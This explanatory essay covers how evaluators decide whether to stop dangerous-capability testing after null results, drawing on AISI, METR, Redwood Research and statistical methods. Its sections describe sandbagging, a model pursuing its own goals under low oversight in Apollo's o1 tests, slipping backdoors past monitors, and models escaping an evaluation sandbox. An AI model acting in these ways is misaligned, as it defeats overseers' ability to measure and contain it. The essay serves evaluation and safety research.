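# When to stop dangerous-capability evaluations after a null result at the highest elicitation level tested

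## What a null result at the top level is, and what depends on it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon, regardless of how the model normally behaves. Developers run these tests on their own models, government institutes and independent firms run others, and decisions about releasing a model depend partly on the results, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A null result is a test in which the hazard that evaluators were looking for did not appear. They must then decide whether to test harder or rule out the hazard.

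The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got such a result in April 2026 when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for staging attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed one range, "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model never completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. If that were the most the team could pay for, it would have to decide whether to keep testing this model for attacks on industrial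 systems or move its people to other work.

AISI did not treat the failure as conclusive. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Its performance on the ranges was also still improving when the tokens ran out. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This doesn't prove that the April test was too weak, because the model had changed in between. But a team that had ruled out industrial attacks in April would have been wrong about Mythos Preview a month later.

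### What the tests measure

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For capability they take a standard formula from the theory of human testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the model succeeds half the time. The chance of success never falls as ability rises, and it never reaches zero. A model somewhat below a task's difficulty will therefore fail most attempts but succeed in a few, so a handful of failures is compatible with considerable ability.

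With propensities, by contrast, either too much or too little can spoil the outcome. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, but a model that is too risk-seeking or too risk-averse will miss it even if it can calculate the averages.

A null result is hard to interpret because a test shows only behaviour, which depends on both what a model can do and what it is willing to do. A model can fail because it lacks the skill, because it refuses, or because it is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the old distinction between competence (having the ability) and performance (successfully showing it). Dangerous-capability evaluations aim to measure competence. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation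 for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or sometimes the model itself, to accomplish. A model may be dangerous even if it obeys instructions faithfully, for example when a criminal is giving them.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety research group, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps:

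1. Choose a risk measure. In Redwood's example this is the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into its developer's code.
2. Build a stand-in task. Researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past a monitor.
3. Elicit. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate. The researchers use the results to estimate, on the cautious side, how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

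A null result can go wrong at any of these. In Cooling Tower, for example, the stand-in task never got as far as testing what its designers built it to test, which weakens the null result. AISI also says that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than real networks. This strengthens the null result, because a model that can't get through an undefended network probably won't get through a defended one. But it does so only to the extent that the model made a real attempt, with enough tokens to do so, which depends on elicitation.

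Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, a score the model will not exceed in a given deployment. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't produce upper bounds. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure proves much less because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. The two positions are fairly close, since Redwood's upper bound comes from the test plus an argument that the elicitation was strong enough, and Barnett and Thiergart deny that the test alone can supply it. Whether a null result can justify stopping depends on how strong that additional argument can be.

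### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The simplest method is prompting: the evaluator rewords the request, or asks the model to plan first and split the job into parts. The next step is to add tools and agent software. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access among the tools. Agent software, often called a scaffold, is the program around the model that feeds results back to it and lets it act again. The effect can be large. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since superseded, at first exploited 5% of the memory bugs in a security benchmark. With the scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

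The evaluator can also allow more computation per attempt, usually by raising the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models tested could finish The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have recorded a null result even for a model that could finish it with a larger budget.

Allowing repeated attempts is a separate way to raise scores. If Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones three times in ten, an evaluator who runs it once will usually see a failure. A model can also submit several answers within one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one condition they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other only that it had been saved. Repeated submission raised scores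 on every benchmark where they studied it. Larger token budgets raised scores less reliably. AISI says that on a set of hard medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget.

The remaining methods change the model itself. Developers can prepare a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, lists this as one way to keep evaluations from understating the worst case. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the dangerous task or a similar one. Outside evaluators often lack the access needed for either method, although anyone can get it by downloading a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are openly published.

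An elicitation level is the kind and amount of elicitation used in a given test. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model showed in that test and the ability it would show with better elicitation. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times as much computation. That estimate is based on past methods and particular tasks, so it gives evaluators reason to expect a gap but doesn't measure the gap in their own tests.

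### Three claims in one result

People tend to make three different claims from a null result: that the hazard was not seen at the level tested, that it is not present at any level an attacker could reach, and that it is not worth testing for again. They easily move from one claim to another, but the evidence for one is rarely enough for another.

"Not seen at this level" describes the result of a test. To support it, evaluators need a complete record of the setup, enough attempts for the absence to be informative, and some assurance that the failures were not crashes or refusals. They also have to report the setup with the claim. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation used is really a claim about a testing configuration. AISI's April write-up on Cooling Tower stays within these limits and states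 both the token budget and the sticking point.

Whether a capability is "not present at any level an attacker could reach" depends on which attacker is meant. Redwood Research says that the evaluator must compare the red team's labour and skill with those of the people it stands in for, and imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, and be more skilled individually. If that red team fails, it is fair to infer that lone wolves would fail too. The same inference about a hostile state is much weaker because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators may not match a state's resources and have little public information on what a state could do. Developers don't always make the comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy half marks on this point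 because the policy listed prompting, fine-tuning and tool use but did not connect them to the effort that real attackers might make.

A null result at the top level supports a more modest claim than "the model cannot do this under any elicitation". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the likelihood ratio to assess how much a null result supports that stronger claim. The ratio is the probability of the result if the hazard is present, divided by its probability if the hazard is absent. For a rare behaviour it is close to 1 however many prompts the evaluator tries, because a capable model would nearly always produce the same null result. Evaluators therefore learn more by specifying an attacker and trying to outdo that attacker at elicitation. This approach stops working when the concern is a model acting on its own, because, as Barnett and Thiergart stress,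 a misaligned model might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

Whether to test again after a null result depends on how likely the hazard still is, how bad it would be, what another round of testing would cost, and whether that round has any real chance of changing what the team does. A team can be right to stop while the hazard remains possible, for instance when the safeguards will be in place whatever the result. Stopping for good can be a mistake even when the hazard is absent, for instance if a new checkpoint is due next month.

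Some policies can reach this decision early. The company policy in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for preliminary tests first, and for in-depth tests only if the preliminary ones can't rule out the hazard. As worded, the policy reserves serious elicitation for the in-depth tests. A model could therefore finish the process because the capability was "not seen" at a low elicitation level.

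### What each mistake costs

If a team stops testing too early and misses a dangerous capability, the model gets weaker security and fewer restrictions on users, because safeguards depend on test results. Nobody then looks for the mistake, because the hazard is considered ruled out. This is a real risk when test budgets are modest. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The error is also hard to undo for models with open weights, because the developer can't recall the copies or add effective restrictions to them.

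Continuing to test indefinitely also takes money and effort, and the amount varies a lot between hazards. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run of a cyber task on average, and always less than $60. The total depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeats. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so the last few percentage points cost far more than the first. Tests in biology can be much harder to repeat. CSIS describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. This is also a null result, and renewing it for each new model would mean recruiting participants and finding laboratory space again.

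Testing can itself do damage. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. More attempts with stronger tools create more chances for that kind of accident.

Stopping can serve safety as well as save resources. Specialists who spend a fifth month confirming that a model can't do one dangerous thing are not checking whether it can do another, and the second hazard may be the real one. Developers can also stop testing without declaring the hazard absent, by assuming it is present and guarding against it. Several have in effect done this for biological misuse. They report that their evaluations no longer rule out a high level of risk, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and have added safeguards. This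 approach has drawbacks too, mostly for the legitimate users the safeguards hinder.

Toxicologists have long had to decide whether to stop testing a substance when a high dose causes no ill effect in animals. For some kinds of test, they have written rules under which they may stop, including the limit test, which uses a single high dose. In medicine, Kaur recalls, early drug approvals took the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require trials large enough to support the claims based on them. An evaluator's top level is harder to define than a toxicologist's top dose, which is a single number that two laboratories can agree on. The top level is a mixture of prompts, tools, tokens, attempts and training, and another evaluator with the same budget might have mixed them differently.

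## Checking that the null result is real

Models fail dangerous-capability tests for many reasons unrelated to the capability, such as a tool crashing, the instructions being cut off, or the model refusing or giving up early. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) calls these incidental failures and argues that a benchmark score mixes the ability being tested with accidents of the test environment. Such accidents make the estimate somewhat too low when a model gets a middling score, but they may account for the entire result when it scores zero.

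### Reading the failed runs

The first check is to read the transcripts, which record step by step what the model wrote, the actions it took and the results. AISI could not have told from the Cooling Tower score alone where the model had got stuck.

The newest official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It advises evaluators to read failed and anomalous runs in particular, looking for misread instructions, formatting errors and refusals too subtle to show up in the totals. If there are too many transcripts for people to read, another language model can scan them, as long as people check a sample of its verdicts. UK AISI's open-source tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation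 against the transcript.

Some faults are hard to see in a transcript. For example, the server may be running a degraded copy of the model, such as one compressed to save memory or set up with the wrong prompt format. The same guidance recommends running a few practice questions and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. A large unexplained shortfall may mean the evaluator is testing a worse model than the one attackers will use.

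Evaluators still need to read failed runs after filtering out crashes, because the agent may have failed through fixable mistakes. METR is a research nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024, it ran an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, ten times on each of 77 tasks. Fewer than 3% of the runs broke down for reasons outside the agent. Trained annotators then read 152 of the failed runs and identified the most important mistake in each. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, meaning that general improvements to the agent would probably remove them. In one run that a crash filter would have missed, the agent had to find the word behind a scrambled code. It wrote a script to search for the word, ran it once, and then submitted "fence" as a guess.

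### Three classes of failure

METR's guidelines for elicitation classify failures by how easily further work would fix them. The evaluator improves the agent on a development set of tasks and takes the final score from a separate test set. METR wants that score to represent what the model could do after moderate further improvement, without the evaluator having to make all those improvements first, so how a failure counts depends on its cause.

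A spurious failure has little to do with a model's ability, and a bug fix, a small amount of training data or a change to the scaffold would remove it on nearly any task. METR's examples include a bug that truncates the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. Evaluators have to address every such failure, even on the test set, by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, correcting the one mistake and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. Counting the run as a success works well enough in a test with hundreds of runs, where it raises the score slightly, but in a test with no successes it would turn a null result into a positive one based on a guess. A team deciding whether to drop a hazard would learn more by rerunning the task.

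A real failure is one with no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept or struggles to use information from earlier in the task. Evaluators make a good-faith effort to overcome these failures on the development set but count them as failures in the test score. METR accepts that the cause may be a crude scaffold that would take a lot of labour to improve, so even a null result made up entirely of real failures doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

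A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. METR gives the example of an agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators may treat this as a spurious failure, or try to fix it on the development set and accept any failures that remain. For dangerous capabilities, the stricter option of treating it as spurious seems right, since an attacker with one task in mind doesn't care whether the fix works elsewhere.

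Deciding which failures are spurious takes judgement. METR suggests that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot a spurious failure of disposition, such as waiting for permission that nobody is going to give. The failure should also recur in the same direction. A model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are probably has a habit that training could correct, whereas if it errs both ways, the problem is more likely to be its judgement. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators may overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some failures as spurious. For a decision about whether to stop testing, overestimating the model is a less serious mistake than underestimating it.

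Fixing the fault behind a spurious failure can expose another fault, so one round of repairs may not be enough. METR took ten failed GPT-4o runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported. The researchers rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one avoided the error, and let the agent continue, repeating the process whenever the error came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the six that still failed, the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens. The sample is tiny, and METR drew it from tasks where it expected spurious failures.

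### The rule for ending elicitation

Evaluators could go on improving an agent indefinitely, so METR gives a rule for when to stop. The team finds the most important causes of failure on the development set, deals with them, and repeats. It may move on to the test set once it has fixed or patched every spurious failure and has also met one of these conditions:

- it has addressed all the major types of failure; or
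- it has addressed the five largest causes, but new types of failure keep emerging as it fixes the old ones.

For a real failure, "addressed" means that the team made an honest attempt, whether or not it worked.

METR gives no reason for choosing five types, though its GPT-4o figures lend the number some support after the fact. The annotators used 17 types of mistake, and the five most common made up about 74% of the failures. The fifth accounted for only 8%, so a sixth could have added at most another 8%. But the count depends on how finely the annotators divide the failures. The two most common types were "bad reasoning", at 28%, and "bad plan", at 16%. Another team could reasonably have merged them, and would then have had to deal with one more type before stopping. A limit on the share of failures left unaddressed would depend less on how they are labeled.

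The rule also works better for a general score than for a null result, because rare types of failure have little effect on an average over many tasks. If a single success on a dangerous task would change the decision, a rare failure may be all that prevents that success.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that its failure classes were natural groupings. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover tests of agents and refers readers to METR's protocol, among other sources, for those. It mostly adds advice on good experimental practice. It recommends that evaluators divide their tasks into a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that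 they don't look at until the final test. AISI's protocol calls for a pilot study and a proper baseline, and its researchers report both the elicitation attempts that helped and those that didn't. Those records are particularly useful with a null result, because anyone who reopens the question will want to know what the first team tried.

### Warning signs in the scores

The pattern of scores can reveal problems that a reader of individual transcripts might miss. The formula for ability and difficulty predicts that an agent's success rate will fall from near 1 to near 0 along a smooth S-shaped curve as tasks get harder. METR treats low scores on relatively easy tasks as a sign that something is wrong with the elicitation. An evaluator who runs only the hard, dangerous task can't make this check, so a null result is much easier to trust when the model has also done well on easier tasks of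 the same kind.

A new model should also not do noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the company's safety report on the model, reports that o1 solved 13% of a set of college-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each, while the earlier o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. METR's scheme treats failures caused by insufficient training in following instructions as spurious, so the lower score is weak evidence about whether o1 was worse at hacking. OpenAI concluded from these results that o1 did not reach the company's threshold for medium cyber risk. That may well have been correct, since o1-preview had not reached it either, but OpenAI should have tried more elicitation first because of the drop in score.

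Large differences between runs of the same task are another warning sign. METR imagines an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The instructions may be ambiguous, the agent may be crashing in some runs, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. Keeping partial scores makes these differences visible. If the evaluators had recorded only whether the agent got full marks, they would have seen six identical failures, even though it came close twice.

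Evaluators should also compare the development and test scores. If the development score is much higher, they may have overfitted the agent to the development tasks. Overfitting can produce a false null result, because an agent full of special instructions for one set of tasks may do worse on another. METR recommends trying a less closely fitted agent to check for this. It also watches for manipulation by the evaluators, who have some freedom to exclude or rerun faulty attempts. If doing so lowers the score significantly, METR counts that as evidence of gaming.

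### METR's tests of o1 in 2024

METR's testing of the o1 preview models ended with many spurious failures still in place. According to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024 and a later version on 3 September, and tested until 9 September. With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than publicly available models and seemed to struggle with tools and feedback. METR then adapted the scaffold so that o1-preview advised other models, and the resulting agent did about as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits. METR concluded in its own summary that the preview models did not exceed the best public model, but that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do.

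OpenAI reports that three months later an early checkpoint of o1 itself also seemed weaker than a public model on the basic scaffold. With an adapted scaffold, which included choosing among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the basic one and roughly matched humans who had two hours per task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR had no information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

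This elicitation was unfinished under METR's own rule. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical study of such tests, notes that METR had far fewer resources for testing an o1 model than its example protocol described as conservative. METR itself expected to underestimate the model's capabilities, because the agents had little computing time and the team had little time to improve the scaffolds. It is hard to say how large the underestimate was. If fixing the spurious failures would have turned two in five of them into successes, as in the GPT-4o experiment, then about 28 of every 100 recorded failures would have been successes. This is only a rough estimate, because the two-in-five rate comes from ten runs of a different model.

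The models completed many of the tasks, so these were not strictly null results. But an evaluator who had stopped at the basic scaffold would have wrongly reported that o1 was no more capable than public models. OpenAI rated o1 low risk for autonomy based on its own evaluations, which it described as a lower bound on the risk.

### Positive controls

Reading transcripts and looking for odd patterns will catch only the problems somebody thinks to look for. Evaluators can test the whole procedure with a positive control, by applying it to a model they know has the ability and seeing whether they find that ability. If they don't, a null result from the same procedure on another model is little evidence that the other model lacks the ability.

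The simplest control is to run the evaluation on a model whose performance is already known. METR tells evaluators to test their procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 and confirm that the score is about what they would expect. It intended to specify the expected score after a full trial. For dangerous capabilities, there may be no suitable reference model, because the evaluators are trying to identify the first model that has the ability. The Mythos Preview checkpoint that finished the Cooling Tower range proved that an AI agent could complete it, but it did so a month after the null result.

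Evaluators can instead take a model with some ordinary, measurable ability and train it to hide that ability. They then test whether their elicitation brings it back. METR proposes a demanding standard for this: the final score should be the same as if nobody had hidden anything. When a procedure falls short of that, a natural measure is the share of the hidden ability that it recovered:

recovery = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) / (full score − score while hidden)

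Suppose a model scores 60% normally and 10% while hiding its ability, and elicitation raises the lower score to 50%. Elicitation has then recovered 40 of the 50 missing points, or 80%. METR did not make measuring this recovery a firm requirement.

Evaluators should also report how often the procedure finds the ability when it is present, because what repeated failures rule out depends on that detection rate. A few successful controls don't establish a high rate. A procedure that works only 60% of the time would still succeed on five out of five controls about 8% of the time.

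### Experiments with hidden abilities

The standard way to hide an ability is a password lock. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models on answers from a weak model and a strong model. The trained models learned to give the strong model's answer when the correct password appeared before and after a problem, and the weak model's answer otherwise. Among the weak examples, 20% had no password and 80% had a wrong one, such as "Swordfish are the best fish," which taught the models to respond only to the correct password. The choice of password made very little difference to the locked models' scores, either before or after elicitation.

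With this design, researchers know the right answer because they can measure the locked model's full ability by typing the password. They can then see how close an evaluator gets without it. However, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that earlier work had easily recovered the hidden abilities, both by prompting and by further training. A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately build with some fault to study it. If the fault is trivial to remove, removing it shows that the test model was weak, and gives little reason to think that the same method would work on a more capable one.

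The 2026 study therefore tried to build harder test models. One stage of training makes the models more resistant to elicitation by prompting, and a later stage makes them more resistant to elicitation by training. The researchers let an automated agent try to draw out the hidden knowledge and tracked how much it recovered on difficult questions as it took more turns. They also required that the models still have the knowledge, because training a model to hide something can destroy it, and an elicitation method hasn't failed if there was nothing left to recover.

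An easy control is informative mainly when the evaluation procedure fails it. If a team can't recover an ability from a simple password-locked model, it shouldn't use the same methods to rule out a hazard. Success is only weak evidence that a null result is real, so the team should report what kind of hidden ability it recovered and by which methods.

### Sandbagging

Researchers train a locked model to hide its ability, whereas a sandbagging model underperforms on purpose. When a model is trying to succeed, each further failure, including with better tools, makes it less likely that the model has the ability. A sandbagging model would fail those attempts even if it had the ability, so they add almost no information.

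A helpful-only version of the model solves only part of the problem. Redwood Research argues that the training used to produce such versions should remove habits that appear across many tasks, such as a general reluctance to do harm. Underperformance confined to a few important tests could remain. Evaluators can also train the model on the dangerous task itself, but this works only if the model also underperforms during training and is penalised for it. If graders can't distinguish a poor effort from a good one, the training won't correct the underperformance.

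The alternative is to argue that sandbagging is unlikely, and Redwood Research describes three kinds of evidence for this. The most direct is evidence that the model can't reason its way to the idea of underperforming. This is harder to show than it was a few years ago. In tests by Apollo Research, a firm that studies deceptive AI, o1 pursued its developers' goals when it believed it was under evaluation and its own goals when it believed it was in use with little oversight. OpenAI reports that this happened in 37% of the scenarios, though Apollo designed them to bring out such behaviour, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, a model from 2024 could adjust its behaviour to a test, so it is hard to argue that much stronger models can't.

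The other evidence comes from the scores. A model that is not sandbagging should continue the trend set by earlier models and do better on easy problems than on hard ones. Both checks require a good estimate of how the model should perform. As Redwood Research acknowledges, many capabilities are hard to predict, and for those an unremarkable score proves little. So the evidence against sandbagging is likely to be stronger for skills with a long record of measurement than for new and unusual ones, where evaluators may have the least idea what a true null result would look like.

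Models sometimes write that they appear to be in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to report such remarks and discuss how they might affect the result. It cautions that a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

### The evaluators' declaration

At the end of the process, METR asks the evaluators for a written report that explains why the agent fell short in each imperfect run on the test set and lists any warning signs. The evaluators also declare that any safety margin they applied is large enough. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and therefore don't expect another team to beat their test score by much. This last declaration covers only known methods, so METR doesn't ask evaluators to rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find a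 large gain within a week.

An outside reviewer with the transcripts can check some of this by confirming that every failed run has a summary and an acceptable reason for counting as a failure. METR also suggests asking another team to try to improve on the score, and later comparing the projected performance with what agents achieve.

METR said only that it knew of no simple intervention (one taking a few hours) that would substantially improve the GPT-4o agent, even though it had classed half the agent's failures as spurious. It could not comfortably have said even that about o1-preview, because it believed that a small amount of fine-tuning or more computation per attempt would improve the results.

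## Calculating what zero successes rule out

Once evaluators are satisfied that the failures are genuine, they can calculate how high the model's success rate could still be. The calculation treats each attempt as an independent trial with the same chance of success, p, so the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model with a high success rate would rarely fail every time, so evaluators can exclude high values of p. By convention, they exclude any value at which n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't exclude satisfies

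(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and solving for p gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this shortcut to doctors in 1983, and statisticians call it the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

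| Failures with no success (n) | Exact upper bound | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic for short runs, which are common when tasks are expensive. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne (2022) suggests 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which gives 45% after five failures and 26% after ten.

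These bounds are weak. If all ten of Mythos Preview's attempts at The Last Ones had failed, AISI could have excluded only success rates above 26%. A model that succeeds three times in ten will fail five attempts in a row about 17% of the time.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the model's true success rate were exactly at the bound, one evaluator in twenty would still see only failures. To claim a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, an evaluator would also need a prior estimate of how likely different rates were. Evaluators should also report whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. As Kaur explains, the two-sided version replaces 0.05 with 0.025, which raises the bound after ten failures from 26% to 31%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note for medical researchers, points out that the same formula works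 for other confidence levels. Excluding a 5% success rate takes 59 trials with no successes at 95% confidence and 90 at 99%.

### From a success rate to an attacker's chances

The bound applies to a single attempt, but an attacker may be able to make many. If the model's true success rate were exactly at the upper bound, an attacker who made as many attempts as the evaluators did would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, evaluators need about 58 trials with no successes for every attempt the attacker can make.

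Repeated attempts help less when a plan depends on many tasks all succeeding. METR's example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities mostly uses routine tasks that a model would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A model that succeeds at such tasks only 10% of the time is very unlikely to complete a plan that requires dozens of them. For a task like building a biological weapon, one success among many parallel attempts may be enough, so METR suggests giving the agent something like ten times the resources and letting it choose between retries, parallel efforts and one big attempt.

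Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, stress that the rule of three (3/n) gives a worst case, and propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate. After 50 trials with no successes, the rule of three gives 6% and their formula gives 0.8%. Evaluators deciding whether to stop need the worst case, because they want to know how high the success rate could still be. But it can mislead them in later calculations. If an attack has three stages and a team multiplies the three upper bounds, the result is more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires. Ranking hazards by their upper bounds mostly ranks them by how little they have been tested. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people reuse them in predictions or decisions. It recommends stating what was known before the test and using the full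 range of uncertainty that remains afterwards.

### The likelihood ratio of a null result

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, advises researchers assessing a claim that a treatment caused no serious side effects to ask how many patients were studied, for how long, and how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. The upper bound accounts only for sample size, but a likelihood ratio also lets evaluators account for how well their procedure detects the hazard.

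Let q1 be the chance that one trial finds the hazard when it is present, which evaluators can estimate with positive controls. Let q0 be the chance that one trial appears to find the hazard when it is absent. For a null result in n independent trials,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

The evaluator multiplies the prior odds that the hazard is present by this ratio. Kaur expresses the ratio in bits, and each bit of evidence from a null result halves the odds.

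If a red-team campaign with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits. A team that started at even odds would then put the probability of the hazard at 10%. Kaur compares this with a passive benchmark, a list of prompts fixed in advance, on which a dangerous model produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model does so half as often. Each prompt that produces no harm then provides about 0.0007 bits, so matching the single campaign takes about 4,400 prompts. At the same rates, AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, would provide 0.38 bits and move a team from 50% to about 44%.

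The figure of 4,400 depends on what counts as an acceptable model. If an acceptable model never produced the harmful output, about 2,200 clean prompts would be enough. The figure also depends on the two rates for the campaign, which Kaur made up for illustration. A team whose procedure has worked on five positive controls out of five can be 95% confident only that q1 is above 55%. If q1 were that low, the failed campaign would provide about one bit instead of three. To be equally confident that q1 is above 90%, the team would need 29 successes in a row on positive controls.

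Failed campaigns can provide little evidence even when q1 is high. Kaur calculates that if q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than the single campaign above. If the two rates are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence. She therefore argues that an attack success rate is not enough to judge a red-teaming procedure.

An easy test can still produce a strong null result if a dangerous model would hardly ever fail it. If q1 rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in the same example while q0 stays at 0.85, one failure provides 3.9 bits. This is why the lack of defenders on AISI's ranges can strengthen a null result. The rate at which the test misses a dangerous model matters most, and reducing it from 10% to 1% multiplies the likelihood ratio from each null result by ten.

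### Where clean benchmarks stop helping

Evaluators can turn the formula around to find how many trials they need. Suppose the dangerous rate is p, the acceptable rate is a fraction r of p, and the team wants a null result to multiply the odds by τ or less. When p is small, the number of clean trials required is approximately

n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The next table gives Kaur's exact figures, with the acceptable rate set at half the dangerous rate. The second row uses a different standard, which requires that a model with the dangerous rate have less than a 5% chance of producing zero successes.

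| What a clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the dangerous rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Wrongly clears a dangerous model less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

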